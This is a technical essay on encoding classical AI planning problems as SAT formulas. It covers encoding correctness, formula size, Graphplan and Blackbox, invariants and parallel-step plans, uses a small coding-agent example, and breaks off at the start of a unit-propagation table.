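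One half of the proof shows that a satisfying assignment gives a plan. It uses induction on time to show that the fact variables at time *t* describe the agent's state after the actions of the first *t* steps. At time 0, this holds because of the initial-state clauses. Assume that it holds at time *t*. If the assignment has an action in step *t*, the precondition clauses guarantee that the agent can take it, and the effect clauses give the facts it changes their new values. The frame axioms allow a fact to change only if the step contains an action that changes it. Since a step contains at most one action, all other facts keep their values, and if the step is empty, every fact does. The fact variables therefore also describe the agent's state at time *t* + 1. At the last time, the goal clauses ensure that this state satisfies the goal.

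Conversely, any plan of at most *n* actions gives an assignment to the variables. The action variables are true for the plan's actions, any remaining steps are empty, and the fact variables have the values they take in the states along the way. This assignment makes every clause true, because each one encodes a condition that holds whenever an agent executes a plan.

If an encoding is missing a clause, the solver may return an invalid plan, which a program can detect with little computation by executing the plan on the original action descriptions. This check can't detect a clause that is too strong when it causes the solver to report that no plan exists within the horizon, because there is no plan to execute.

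### Adding requirements

A user who wants to exclude certain plans can do so by adding clauses. Any assignment that satisfies the longer formula also satisfies the original one, so the extra clauses can remove plans but not add any, and any plan the solver returns is still valid.

The horizon-4 formula for the coding agent has nine solutions. Four are the plan patch, test, deploy with an idle step in different places, and the other five have four actions. In one of these, the agent deploys the old code first and then patches, tests and deploys again. A team that never wants to ship the bug can exclude this plan by adding ¬deploy ∨ P for every step. If it wants at most one deployment, it can add a clause such as ¬deploy₀ ∨ ¬deploy₁ for each of the six pairs of steps. A release freeze in step 2 is the single clause ¬deploy₂. With the freeze, horizon 3 has no solution, but at horizon 4 the agent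 can patch, test, wait and deploy.

Requirements on intermediate states are just as direct. If the tests have to pass at time 2, the extra clause is T₂. Kautz and Selman also point out that logic can define one fact in terms of others. In the blocks world, a standard test domain in which a robot stacks blocks, a block is clear exactly when no block is on it. Most STRIPS descriptions treat "clear" as a separate fact that each action has to update. For the coding agent, a new fact R, "ready for release", could mean that the bug is fixed and the tests pass:

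$$(\lnot R_t \lor P_t) \land (\lnot R_t \lor T_t) \land (R_t \lor \lnot P_t \lor \lnot T_t)$$

No action has to mention R. R must not have explanatory frame axioms, because no action lists it as an effect and the axioms would keep it at its initial value.

Idle steps make plans harder to count, since one plan can correspond to several assignments. Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, therefore require every step after an empty one to be empty too. For the coding agent, this takes three clauses for each pair of neighbouring steps, such as patch₀ ∨ test₀ ∨ deploy₀ ∨ ¬patch₁. It reduces the nine solutions at horizon 4 to six, one for each plan of at most four actions. Their tool, Planalyst, compiles such formulas into a form that allows fast counting. It performed well compared with planners that enumerate plans, especially when there were very many plans.

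The same formula can answer questions about all plans within the horizon. A solver can check whether every plan includes a test if ¬test is added for each step. If the result is unsatisfiable, every plan includes a test. Speck and colleagues also ask what share of the plans contains a given action. In their example, a researcher has to wake up and give a conference talk. One of the two plans includes getting ready first, so that action has a probability of 0.5.

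Extra clauses can interact, however. Together, the release freeze and the rule that idle steps come last exclude the plan patch, test, wait, deploy. The remaining solutions all fill the time with a needless action, such as testing twice. Pushing idle steps to the end is harmless only if no other requirement depends on when things happen.

### A machine-checked encoding

The proof above is on paper and doesn't cover bugs in a real planner's encoder, which is a program with many optimisations. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, wrote an encoder and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Their encoding uses explanatory frame axioms and lets several actions share a step if they don't interfere with each other. Their induction has the same outline, but they also had to prove that the agent can carry out the actions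 of a step in any order.

Abdulaziz and Kurz split the translation into stages, each with its own theorem. The input is a grounded problem in the file format of Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner. The encoder first turns this into a more abstract description whose variables can have several values, then into true-or-false facts, then into a formula, and finally into numbered clauses. The ideas in the proof are simple, but getting the definitions right took a lot of work. For example, the first stage is correct only if no action has conditional effects (effects that occur only in some states), and Abdulaziz and Kurz write that they realized this only while developing the formal proof. The encoder has about 1,200 lines of code, and the proof has about 17,500.

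The solver can remain unverified. If it returns an assignment, a verified decoder checks that the assignment satisfies the formula before producing a plan. If it reports that no satisfying assignment exists, it has to supply a proof, which a separate verified program checks. This proof shows only that the formula is unsatisfiable. To conclude that the planning problem has no plan within the horizon, we also need to know that the formula represents the problem correctly. Eriksson and Helmert described this as an open problem in 2020, and the verified encoder solves it.

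Abdulaziz and Kurz then used their encoder as a reference for testing Madagascar, a leading SAT-based planner written by Rintanen. They ran both on problems from past planning competitions, at horizons from 2 to 100 and at computed upper bounds on plan length, and solved the formulas with the SAT solver Kissat. In at least 24 problems from variants of two domains, Rovers and PARCPrinter, Madagascar produced an unsatisfiable formula although a plan existed within the horizon. It had added clauses that wrongly forbade some pairs of actions from sharing a step. A planner with this fault may still find a plan at a longer horizon, but it will be wrong that no shorter plan exists. I think this is the best argument for verifying an encoder, since checking the plans that Madagascar returned would never have exposed the error.

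The verified encoder is about ten times slower than Madagascar's and often runs out of memory, because it builds the whole formula before writing any of it to a file. With 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes for each problem and horizon, Kissat found solutions for 986 of Madagascar's formulas in the logistics domain and for 358 of the verified ones. When the verified encoder did finish, Kissat usually solved its formula in significantly less time than Madagascar's. The guarantee starts from the grounded file, so anyone who begins with PDDL still has to trust the program that grounds it.

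A practical certificate is much harder to get for the stronger claim that a problem has no plan of any length. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that such a certificate may have to be exponentially long in the worst case, unless NP equals PSPACE. They apply the method of Abdulaziz and Kurz to actions with durations, using a verified translation into timed automata (state machines with clocks) instead of clauses.

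## Keeping the formula small

A SAT-based planner normally writes out the whole formula before the solver starts, which Kautz called the "most fundamental limitation" of the approach. The coding agent's formula had only 53 clauses, but one airport problem from the 2004 planning competition needed 13.8 million clauses and 249,738 variables. MiniSat, a good solver of the time, solved it in 28 seconds. When a problem has many objects, and facts that relate several of them, the formula may not fit in memory. Solvers were far more limited in 1996, when Kautz and colleagues reported that a systematic solver took six hours on formulas with 2,800 variables, and that Walksat, which searches by random local changes, could handle about 10,000.

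### Where the size comes from

Grounding causes most of the growth. In the blocks world, the action move(*x*, *y*, *z*) takes block *x* off *y* and puts it on *z*. With 20 blocks there are 20³ = 8,000 ways to fill in the three arguments, counting useless ones such as moving a block onto itself, and the linear encoding has a variable for each of them at every step. There are only 420 facts, 400 of the form "*x* is on *y*" and 20 of the form "*x* is clear".

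Let *A* be the number of ground actions, *F* the number of ground facts and *n* the horizon. The linear encoding has on the order of *nA* + *nF* variables, and its total length in literals is on the order of

$$nA^2 + nAF$$

The *A*² term comes from the clauses that forbid two actions in the same step, and the *AF* term comes from the classical frame axioms, which list what each action leaves unchanged. With 20 blocks, each step has about 32 million forbidden pairs and 6.7 million frame axioms, so the formula for a 20-move plan would have more than 770 million clauses.

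The number of arguments each action takes matters most, because the number of actions grows as the number of objects raised to that power. With three arguments, doubling the number of blocks multiplies the actions by eight and the forbidden pairs of actions by 64. Kautz and colleagues concluded that actions with three or more arguments generally make the plain linear encoding infeasible.

### One variable per argument

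Operator splitting replaces the variable for each action with a variable for each possible value of each argument. Instead of one variable for "move A from B to C", the formula has three: "the object is A", "the source is B" and "the destination is C". With 20 blocks, each step needs 3 × 20 = 60 variables instead of 8,000. To allow only one move per step, the encoding only has to prevent any argument from having two values at once, which takes 570 clauses.

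Many clauses also get simpler, because they can leave out arguments that don't matter. Any move with source B leaves B clear, whichever block moves and wherever it goes. One clause, "if the source is B, then B is clear afterwards", therefore replaces 400. Ernst and colleagues call this factoring. Factoring requires a few extra clauses (60 per step here) to ensure that a move with one argument has all three, since otherwise the solver could choose a source and move nothing.

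Another remedy is to use explanatory frame axioms, which state what could have caused a change. There are two per fact, so 20 blocks need only 840 per step. Each can be long, since 400 moves could make a given block clear, and in the worst case they are no shorter in total than classical axioms. But usually few actions can explain a given change, so the saving is large. The two remedies work well together, as the counts for one step with 20 blocks show.

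| Encoding | Action variables | Frame axioms | Clauses for one action per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole actions, classical axioms | 8,000 | about 6.7 million | about 32 million |
| Whole actions, explanatory axioms | 8,000 | 840 | about 32 million |
| Split actions, explanatory axioms | 60 | 1,640 | 570 |

The last row has more frame axioms because "B is now on C" needs two explanations, one for the object and one for the destination, but each of these clauses has only three literals.

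With split actions, two moves can no longer share a step. If the objects are A and D and the sources are B and E, the variables don't show which block came from where. Splitting was still worthwhile in the blocks world. With it, Walksat found a shortest plan of 36 steps for a problem with 19 blocks in about 16 minutes, using a formula of 6,764 variables. Kautz and Selman (1996) knew of no other planner that could solve problems of that size optimally without special search advice.

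### Removing actions or states

If two neighbouring states are known, it is usually easy to work out which actions led from one to the other. The formula can then do without action variables altogether. Kautz and Selman wrote such state-based encodings by hand for a logistics domain, in which trucks and planes carry packages. One rule covers every package *p* that is at a location *l*:

$$\mathrm{at}(p,l)_t \rightarrow \mathrm{at}(p,l)_{t+1} \lor \exists v\,\big(\mathrm{in}(p,v)_{t+1} \land \mathrm{at}(v,l)_t \land \mathrm{at}(v,l)_{t+1}\big)$$

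One rule states that a package at a location either stays there or goes into some vehicle *v* that is parked there before and after the step. (For a fixed set of vehicles, "some vehicle *v*" stands for a long "or".) A second rule states that a package in a vehicle either stays in it or ends up where the vehicle is parked. Driving and flying need no rules beyond the requirement that each vehicle is always at exactly one location.

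On the hardest logistics problem tested, this encoding had 1,141 variables after simplification, compared with 2,809 for an encoding generated automatically from the data structure of another planner, Graphplan. The time Walksat took to solve it fell from about four minutes to two seconds. A program then has to recover the actions from the states. This took only linear time in the domains examined, but it is NP-complete in general.

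A program can also remove variables by resolution. It derives *C* ∨ *D* from the clauses *x* ∨ *C* and ¬*x* ∨ *D*, where *C* and *D* stand for the remaining literals. Once it has done this for every such pair, it can delete all clauses that contain *x* or ¬*x* without changing whether the formula is satisfiable. Whether this makes the formula smaller depends on how many new clauses it adds.

Kautz and colleagues found that removing the action variables can make the formula exponentially larger. Suppose any of three actions can make a fact true, and each action has two preconditions. Without the action variables, the rule becomes "if the fact is newly true, then both preconditions of the first action held, or both of the second, or both of the third". Writing this rule as clauses takes one clause for each way of picking one precondition from every action, which is 2³ = 8 clauses. With 20 such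 actions, it takes more than a million.

Removing states from the Graphplan-based encoding increases its size only polynomially. If action *a* needs a fact that only *b* or *c* can supply, the encoding needs just one clause, "if *a* happens, then *b* or *c* happened in the step before". This works because the encoding includes dummy actions that only preserve a fact, and these carry the information about the state. The airport formula with 13.8 million clauses came from an action-based encoding.

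Removing actions often produces fewer clauses than the worst case. In the blocks world, 20 different moves could put B on C, one for each source, and each has three preconditions. Expanding these without simplification gives 3²⁰ clauses, about 3.5 billion. But all 20 moves require B and C to be clear, so the expansion reduces to three clauses: B was clear, C was clear, and B was on something. This may be why hand-written state-based encodings did so well despite the discouraging theory.

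### Causal links instead of states

Kautz and colleagues also proposed an encoding that uses named steps, with no states and no fixed order. Each precondition of a step must have a causal link to an earlier step that makes it true. Any step that would make the precondition false must come before the link begins or after it ends. These constraints replace the frame axioms.

They illustrate it with three blocks, where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The plan has three moves. A must be clear before it can be moved, and the link for this precondition starts at the step that takes C off A. C must also be clear before it can be moved, so B can be placed on C only after C has left A. Once the moves and links are fixed, only one order is possible.

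With ground facts, this encoding is large. *Encodings based on Causal proofs*, a set of slides on the method, gives about *n*²*F* variables for links and *n*³*F* clauses for protecting them, where *n* is the number of steps and *F* is the number of ground facts. The "lifted" version leaves the arguments of each step open, as in move(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *zᵢ*). A link from step 1 to step 3 might then require only that *x*₃ and *y*₁ are the same block. The formula contains variables for such equalities instead of one for every possible fact. If the number of objects grows in proportion to the length of the plan, the lifted encoding has on the order of *n*² variables and *n*³ literals, compared with *n*⁴ and *n*⁵ for the ground version.

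Kautz and colleagues concluded that the lifted causal encoding beats all the others asymptotically, though they had not yet tested whether its constant factors were tolerable. In the blocks world, its advantage over the encoding with split actions and explanatory axioms is only in the number of variables, since both grow as *n*³ in literals by the counts in the table above.

### What a compiler found

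The 1996 experiments relied partly on formulas written by hand, so it was unclear how much of their success a program could reproduce. Ernst and colleagues built a compiler, Medic, that reads STRIPS problems and can produce eight encodings. It combines either kind of frame axiom with one of four ways to represent actions:

- Regular: one variable for each ground action.
- Simply split: separate argument variables for each kind of action, as above.
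- Overloaded split: one set of argument variables shared by all kinds of action, plus a variable for which kind it is.
- Bitwise: a number for each ground action, written in binary, so that 13 variables are enough for 8,000 actions.

They tested all eight on problems that included logistics, the blocks world and the Tower of Hanoi. The regular and simply split representations with explanatory frame axioms produced the smallest formulas, and Walksat also solved these quickly. The regular representation's success was surprising because Kautz and Selman had dismissed it as impractical. It benefits from allowing several compatible actions in one step, which shortens the horizon and removes many of the forbidden pairs.

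The bitwise encoding did worst, although it starts with the fewest variables. Every mention of an action becomes a combination of up to 13 literals, which makes the clauses long and numerous. Medic runs a general simplifier on each formula, for example to fix variables whose values are already forced. The simplifier reduced the bitwise formulas only slightly, probably because the same few variables represent every action. After simplification, other encodings had fewer variables and fewer clauses than the bitwise one.

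Factoring cut the number of variables by about half, clauses by 70% and total literals by 80% for simply split actions with explanatory axioms. Type analysis uses facts that no action ever changes, such as "A is a block", to avoid generating impossible actions. It shrank the classical encodings by about two thirds but did not shrink the regular explanatory encoding further, because the simplifier already made the same reductions without it. On the problems that allowed a comparison, Medic's best formula always seemed to be within a factor of two of the hand-written one.

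A smaller formula isn't always easier to solve, however. Kautz and Selman's blocks-world formulas included redundant rules, such as that at most one block can sit directly on another. Ernst and colleagues removed these rules from three problems. In the largest, the number of clauses fell from 50,457 to 22,535, but Walksat, which had solved the original in about 380 seconds, found no solution in 7,000 seconds. The redundant rules had let the simplifier fix more variables, and I suspect they also guided the search.

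In *SAS+ Planning as Satisfiability*, Huang, Chen and Zhang (2012) later made the formula smaller by changing how it represents states. They describe a package's position with one variable that has many possible values, instead of a separate true-or-false fact for each place. Their formula has a Boolean variable for each possible change of value, such as "the package goes from the depot into truck 1", and separate clauses that match these changes to actions. Different actions can share a change, so there are typically far fewer changes than actions. The encoding used less time and memory than existing STRIPS-based encodings and solved some large problems that those encodings could not.

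### Planning without full grounding

All of these encodings except the lifted causal one still list every ground fact or every ground change. In *Encoding Lifted Classical Planning in Propositional Logic* (2022), Höller and Behnke returned to the idea of leaving facts out. Their planner, LiSAT, represents a plan as a sequence of positions, each with one action and slots for its arguments. Different actions use the same slots for arguments of the same type, so a transport domain with driving, picking up and dropping needs only four: one for a vehicle, two for locations and one for a package.

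LiSAT has no variables for intermediate states. For each precondition, the solver chooses an "achiever", which is either the initial state or an earlier action that makes the precondition true. No action in between may make it false again. For example, a vehicle must be at a package's location to pick it up. An earlier drive action achieves this if its vehicle is the one doing the pickup and its destination is the pickup location. The formula needs only those two equalities, regardless of where the vehicle came from.

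This resembles the lifted causal encoding of 1996, but LiSAT fixes the order of the steps, which saves a factor of *n*. A direct encoding would need clauses for every combination of an action, its achiever and a possible "destroyer" between them. For 100 steps, that is 161,700 combinations. LiSAT adds variables for whether the achiever comes before position *k*, so each clause relates only the action and the destroyer, which gives 4,950 pairs. The formula grows with the square of the plan's length instead of the cube.

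Höller and Behnke tested LiSAT on 862 problems from domains chosen to be hard to ground, allowing 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. When the planners had to find a shortest plan, LiSAT solved 395. The best lifted planner that searches through states solved 164, and Madagascar, which grounds everything before it builds its formula, solved at most 77. Even with 20 gigabytes, Madagascar ran out of memory on many problems while generating formulas.

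When any plan would do, LiSAT solved 592 problems. In this mode it first requires each achiever to be close to the action that needs it, and loosens the limit only if it finds no plan. This removes many clauses, and in some domains a distance of one step is enough. (Part of the increase comes simply from not having to prove that no shorter plan exists.)

Filipe and Behnke's 2026 encoding avoids the quadratic growth. It keeps LiSAT's ungrounded actions but restores a description of the state at every time step. The clauses for a step then refer only to the states just before and after it, so the formula grows linearly with the plan's length. Describing the states requires grounding the facts. This takes less computation than grounding actions, since facts usually have fewer arguments, but it can still take too much.

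They therefore ground facts only partly, using groups of facts of which at most one can be true at a time. For example, a package is either at one location or in one vehicle. For each package, the formula records which kind of fact holds ("at" or "in") and which object fills the open place, here the location or vehicle. This shrinks the formula most when a fact has several open places. If three places can each hold any of 100 objects, full grounding gives a million facts. Using one variable per object and place takes 300 variables, and encoding the objects as binary numbers takes only 21. Binary numbers had worked badly for representing whole actions in 1997, but here they represent only objects within a state.

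On 882 hard-to-ground problems, again with shortest plans required, the results were as follows.

| Planner | Facts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| New encoding, binary | partly grounded | 463 |
| New encoding, one variable per object | partly grounded | 439 |
| LiSAT | not grounded | 427 |
| New encoding, baseline version | fully grounded | 298 |
| CPDDL, best search-based planner | not grounded | 220 |
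| Madagascar, better setting | fully grounded | 102 |

The binary version beat LiSAT in five of the nine domains, tied in one and lost in three. Its lead in total problems solved depends on a further optimisation, which drops any kind of fact that no action needs as a precondition, except for the individual facts in the goal. Without this, it solved 402 problems, fewer than LiSAT. Nearly all of the difference comes from Visitall, where a robot has to visit a set of places and no action depends on which ones it has already visited. LiSAT doesn't need this optimisation because it encodes only preconditions and goals.

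Linear growth also didn't make the new formulas shorter at the plan lengths tested. For the same plan length, the binary version always had more clauses than LiSAT, usually 10 to 100 times as many, because the rules for partly grounded facts are complicated. In most cases it had fewer variables, sometimes by a factor of up to 100. The linear encoding should also have fewer clauses once plans are long enough, but the measured advantage in coverage can't be due to shorter formulas. Which planner was faster depended on the domain.

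Both LiSAT and the new encoding allow only one action per step, so a plan with 60 actions needs a horizon of at least 60 even if many of those actions are independent. Filipe and Behnke suggest combining partial grounding with parallel actions as future work.

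## Plans with several actions in one step

With one action per step, the horizon has to be at least as long as the plan, but many actions in a plan don't depend on each other. Suppose a rocket with fuel for one flight has to carry ten pieces of cargo to another place. The shortest plan has 21 actions: ten loads, the flight and ten unloads. If all the loads can share one step and all the unloads another, a horizon of 3 is enough.

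A shorter horizon means fewer variables and clauses. In a 2006 paper on parallel plans, Rintanen, Heljanko and Niemelä add that sharing steps also helps because the solver no longer has to consider every order of independent actions. The rocket problem has one shortest plan with shared steps, but about 13 trillion with one action per step, because there are 10! orders for the loads and 10! for the unloads.

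### Graphplan

Kautz and Selman took the idea of shared steps from Graphplan, a planner that doesn't use a SAT solver. *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (Blum and Furst, 1997) explains that Graphplan first builds a "planning graph" with alternating layers of facts and actions. The first layer holds the facts true at the start. An action enters the next layer if all the facts it needs are present, and the facts it makes true enter the layer after that. Each fact also has a "maintain" action, which needs the fact and makes it true again, so a fact that has entered the graph stays in all later fact layers. Each fact layer therefore lists everything that might be true at that time, including facts that can't be true together.

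In Blum and Furst's example, a rocket R has to take cargo A and B from L to P. The table lists only what is new in each layer.

| Time | New facts | New actions in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B and R at L; R has fuel | load A, load B, fly to P |
| 1 | A in R, B in R, R at P | unload A at L, unload B at L |
| 2 | none | unload A at P, unload B at P |
| 3 | A at P, B at P | |

Graphplan also marks pairs of actions and pairs of facts that exclude each other. Two actions in the same layer exclude each other if one makes false a fact that the other needs or makes true, or if one needs a fact that excludes a fact the other needs. Two facts exclude each other if every action that makes the first true excludes every action that makes the second true.

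These rules explain why unloading at P enters the graph so late. Unloading A there requires A to be in the rocket and the rocket to be at P. Both facts are present at time 1, but they exclude each other then, because only loading can have put A in the rocket, only flying can have brought the rocket to P, and flying removes the rocket from the place where loading needs it. They are compatible at time 2, because A can stay in the rocket during the flight. The goals first appear at time 3, so Graphplan can rule out plans of one or two steps without any search.

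Once all the goals are present and no two of them exclude each other, Graphplan searches backwards. It picks an action for each goal, avoiding excluded pairs, and the preconditions of these actions become the goals one layer earlier. If the search fails, Graphplan adds another step to the graph and tries again. On a problem about changing a flat tyre, it found a plan with 19 actions in 12 steps in just over a second. Two leading planners of the time, Prodigy and UCPOP, found no plan within ten minutes when given the goals in the standard order.

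The graph can sometimes show that a problem has no plan of any length. Facts never leave the graph, and a compatible pair stays compatible, so eventually two neighbouring fact layers are identical and all later layers are the same. If a goal is still missing then, or two goals still exclude each other, no plan exists. This test misses some unsolvable problems. For example, no plan can put block A on B, B on C and C on A, but any two of these goals can be achieved together. Blum and Furst therefore added a second test, which compares the sets of goals that the search has found to be unreachable and detects every unsolvable problem.

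### From the graph to clauses

In 1996, Kautz and Selman pointed out that a planning graph is already close to a propositional formula. The translation needs three kinds of clauses in addition to those for the initial state and the goals. In this example, inA means "A is in the rocket", keepA is the maintain action for that fact, atA means "A is at L", and atR means "the rocket is at L".

| Rule | Clauses for step 1 |
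|---|---|
| A true fact needs an action that gives it | ¬inA₂ ∨ loadA₁ ∨ keepA₁ |
| An action needs its preconditions | ¬loadA₁ ∨ atA₁ and ¬loadA₁ ∨ atR₁ |
| Conflicting actions can't share a step | ¬loadA₁ ∨ ¬fly₁ |

The maintain actions replace frame axioms. Since inA is a precondition of keepA, the formula also contains ¬keepA₁ ∨ inA₁. Resolving this with the first clause in the table gives ¬inA₂ ∨ loadA₁ ∨ inA₁, which is the explanatory frame axiom for inA.

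Because the translation has no effect clauses, a satisfying assignment can contain spurious actions, as Kautz and colleagues note, such as loading A in a step after which A is still outside the rocket. The rest of the plan can't depend on an effect that didn't happen, so the program that extracts the plan from the assignment can delete these actions.

*Unifying SAT-based and Graph-based Planning* (Kautz and Selman, 1999) describes Blackbox, a complete planner built around this translation. Kautz and Selman suspected that Graphplan was better at building its graph than at searching it, and that SAT solvers were better at searching. Blackbox builds the graph for a given number of steps, including the excluded pairs, and translates it into clauses. A general-purpose simplifier shortens the formula, and a SAT solver tries to solve it. If there is no solution, Blackbox adds a step and tries again.

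The experiments support their guess. On a logistics problem called log.a, with the right number of steps given in advance, Graphplan took 31.5 minutes and Blackbox took 5 seconds. On the two largest logistics problems, Graphplan found no plan in 24 hours, while Blackbox took 9 and 28 seconds. Both programs build the graph with the same code, so the difference in time must come from what they do after building it.

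But the graph also makes the formula easier to solve. Medic, the 1997 compiler, encoded log.a directly from the STRIPS description, with 3,510 variables and 16,168 clauses. Blackbox's formula for the same problem had fewer variables (2,709) but many more clauses (27,522). The solver that took 5 seconds on Blackbox's formula could not solve Medic's within 24 hours with any of the settings Kautz and Selman tried. Blackbox's formula had fewer variables because the graph leaves out facts and actions that can't occur yet. Most of the extra clauses are exclusions, which let the solver draw more conclusions from each choice it makes.

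Before the search, a program can use a little computation to work out more than the excluded pairs. Blackbox's simplifier gives one variable a trial value, follows the consequences, and fixes the variable at the opposite value if it reaches a contradiction. On the four logistics formulas, this fixed between 23% and 36% of the variables. Following the consequences of the clauses without trial values fixed at most 2%.

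The approach works poorly when actions can't share steps. In the blocks world with a single robot arm, the graph needs a layer for every move, and each layer has very many exclusions. A problem with 15 blocks and 28 steps produced 2.5 million clauses, and the solver ran out of memory. Kautz and Selman then added effect clauses and dropped the exclusions that followed from other clauses. This left about 917,000 clauses, and the solver finished in 1.3 hours.

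### Invariants

Some exclusions are temporary, such as the one between "A is in the rocket" and "the rocket is at P". Others hold in every state the plan could reach. For example, the rocket is never at both L and P, and A is never both in the rocket and at L. A rule that holds in all reachable states is called an invariant. Most invariants planners use have the form ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*, and algorithms can find many of them in polynomial time without building a planning graph.

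Adding invariants can save the solver a lot of work, and it removes no plans because every valid plan already satisfies them. A SAT solver doesn't have to start from the initial state, so it may try an assignment in which the rocket is at both L and P at time 5. The other clauses rule this out only indirectly, because a rocket in two places at time 5 must have been in two places at time 4, and so on back to time 0, where the initial state allows only one. With many places, the solver may have to rule out many such pairs at each time. The invariant ¬atL₅ ∨ ¬atP₅ gives the contradiction immediately. If there are 20 places, with an invariant for each pair, putting the rocket in one place makes the other 19 location facts false at once.

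In an overview of the field, Rintanen describes invariants as often critical for efficiency and most of the other exclusions in a planning graph as unnecessary. Rintanen, Heljanko and Niemelä compared Blackbox's formulas with their own, which allow the same kind of shared steps but contain far fewer exclusions between actions. For a blocks-world problem with 58 steps, Blackbox's formula had 11.1 million clauses and took the solver 24 seconds, while theirs had about 697,000 clauses and took 1 second. Blackbox did better on some easier problems, including a logistics problem that took 2.2 seconds with its formula and 7.8 with theirs. The three researchers attribute Blackbox's advantage on these problems to the graph's information about what is impossible in the early steps, which the solver has to derive when it uses their formula.

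### Any order or some order

In a Graphplan plan, the actions of a step can run in any order and lead to the same state. Rintanen calls this a for-all-step (∀-step) plan. In an exists-step (∃-step) plan, the actions of a step need only one order that works. Dimopoulos, Nebel and Koehler proposed this notion in 1997. A problem has a plan of one kind exactly when it has a plan of the other, since the actions of a step can run over several steps instead, in an order that works.

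Both notions rely on a test for whether one action can get in another's way. For STRIPS actions, *a* affects *b* if it makes false a fact that *b* needs:

$$\mathrm{del}(a) \cap \mathrm{pre}(b) \neq \emptyset$$

Here pre(*b*) is the set of *b*'s preconditions. Two actions interfere if either affects the other. The for-all-step encoding has the clause ¬*aₜ* ∨ ¬*bₜ* for every interfering pair *a* and *b* and every step *t*. The precondition clauses ensure that all the actions in a step are possible at its start, and the effect clauses ensure that their effects don't contradict each other. If no action can make another's preconditions false, the actions can run in any order and always lead to the same final state.

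Rintanen illustrates the difference with four Russian dolls, numbered from smallest to largest, which all start out empty and side by side.

| Action | Needs | Makes false |
|---|---|---|
| *a₁*: put 1 into 2 | 1 out, 2 out, 2 empty | 1 out, 2 empty |
| *a₂*: put 2 into 3 | 2 out, 3 out, 3 empty | 2 out, 3 empty |
| *a₃*: put 3 into 4 | 3 out, 4 out, 4 empty | 3 out, 4 empty |

Action *a₂* affects *a₁*, because doll 1 can't go into doll 2 once doll 2 is inside doll 3. In the same way, *a₃* affects *a₂*. The for-all-step encoding therefore doesn't let either pair share a step. It allows *a₁* and *a₃* to share one, but *a₂* has to come after *a₁* and before *a₃*, so the shortest for-all-step plan has three steps.

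An exists-step plan needs only one step, because all three actions are possible at the start and, in the order *a₁*, *a₂*, *a₃*, none of them affects a later one. With *n* dolls, the horizon falls from *n* − 1 to 1.

The solver could look for a suitable order in each step, but the clauses for this take up a lot of space. Rintanen and colleagues instead fix one order of all the actions before the search. They forbid two actions from sharing a step only if the earlier one in this order affects the later one. These clauses are a subset of the for-all-step clauses, so the formula has fewer clauses per step and also needs fewer steps.

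The chosen order affects how many of these clauses are needed. With *a₁*, *a₂*, *a₃*, the dolls problem needs none. The reverse order requires both clauses, and the plan again needs three steps. The other four orders each require one clause, and the plan needs two steps. A program can look for a good order by drawing an arrow from each action to those it affects, and it can ignore pairs that can never occur together. If the arrows form no cycle, some order makes all the clauses unnecessary. Rintanen and colleagues found no cycles in the problems they examined from several standard domains, including logistics and the blocks world.

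The number of clauses that are still necessary can grow with the square of the number of actions. Rintanen and colleagues reduce this to linear growth by adding a chain of extra variables for each fact. An action that makes the fact false switches on the next variable in the chain, which switches on the one after it, and so on. Each variable blocks one later action that needs the fact. The for-all-step version needs a chain in each direction, while the exists-step version needs only one.

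The exists-step encoding is stricter than the definition. The definition would let the coding agent patch, test and deploy in one step, since those actions work in that order. The encoding rules this out because the agent can't test before the bug is fixed, and patching and testing have opposite effects on T. Allowing such steps seems to require the intermediate states that shared steps are meant to avoid. Even checking whether a given set of STRIPS actions has a workable order is NP-hard under the full definition.

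Despite this restriction, the gain is often large. In the rocket problem, flying affects loading but loading doesn't affect flying, so loading and flying can share a step and the plan takes two steps instead of three. The logistics problem that had taken 7.8 seconds needed 9 steps instead of 15, and the solver found a plan in 0.33 seconds. Rintanen and colleagues report that the exists-step encoding was often ten to a hundred times faster than the for-all-step one. It brought no such gain in the blocks world, where only one action at a time is possible.

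A stricter kind of for-all-step plan requires every action to happen as early as possible. Without this rule, ten independent actions that could each happen in either of two steps give 2¹⁰ equivalent plans. The rule leaves only one, but it requires many long clauses, and in tests it gave no advantage on most problems.

### Fewer steps, more actions

A plan with the fewest steps isn't necessarily the quickest to carry out. Actions that share a step may have very different durations, and it may not be possible to perform them at the same time. The crew might have only one crane for loading the rocket. In an exists-step plan, the order of actions within a step can also matter, since the rocket can't take on cargo after it leaves. Rintanen therefore regards the number of steps as a rather uninteresting measure of plan quality, and shared steps mainly as a way to reduce the search.

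The plan with the fewest steps may not have the fewest actions. Suppose a coding agent has to reformat three files. It can edit each file separately, which takes three actions in one step. Or it can install a formatting tool and then run it on all three files, which takes two actions in two steps. A planner that tries one-step plans first will return the plan with three actions.

The same trade-off appears in the benchmarks. This table gives the smallest number of steps under each notion and the average number of actions in the plans that Rintanen and colleagues found.

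| Problem | For-all-step plans | Exists-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 32 steps, 40 actions | 17 steps, 58 actions |
| Satellite | 6 steps, 122 actions | 4 steps, 192 actions |
| Logistics | 13 steps, 124 actions | 8 steps, 123 actions |
| Gripper | 15 steps, 23 actions | 8 steps, 23 actions |

Some of the extra actions are probably unnecessary, because the formula doesn't penalise them. In the satellite problem, four-step plans had between 82 and 274 actions. Extra clauses can limit the number of actions, but this gives the plan with the fewest actions only for the given number of steps. A plan with even fewer actions might need more steps, as the formatting example shows.

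To prove that a plan with *n* actions has the fewest possible, a planner may have to rule out a plan with *n* − 1 actions in *n* − 1 steps. For the 40-action elevator plan, the formula would need 39 steps with one action in each, although a horizon of 17 was enough to find a plan.

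## Solving the formula and choosing the plan length

A SAT-based planner's running time depends on which horizons it tries and how long its solver takes on each formula. The example of the coding agent that has to patch a bug, test the code and deploy it illustrates both, because its formulas are small enough to solve by hand.

### Unit propagation

If a clause has only one literal, the solver must make that literal true. The same applies to the last literal of a longer clause once all the others are false. This may leave another clause with only one literal that isn't false, which forces another value, and so on. This process is called unit propagation.

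At horizon 2, the coding agent's formula has five clauses with one literal each: ¬P₀, T₀ and ¬D₀ for the initial state, and P₂ and D₂ for the goal. These are enough to start the chain.

| Forced value | Clause | Why |
|---|---|---|
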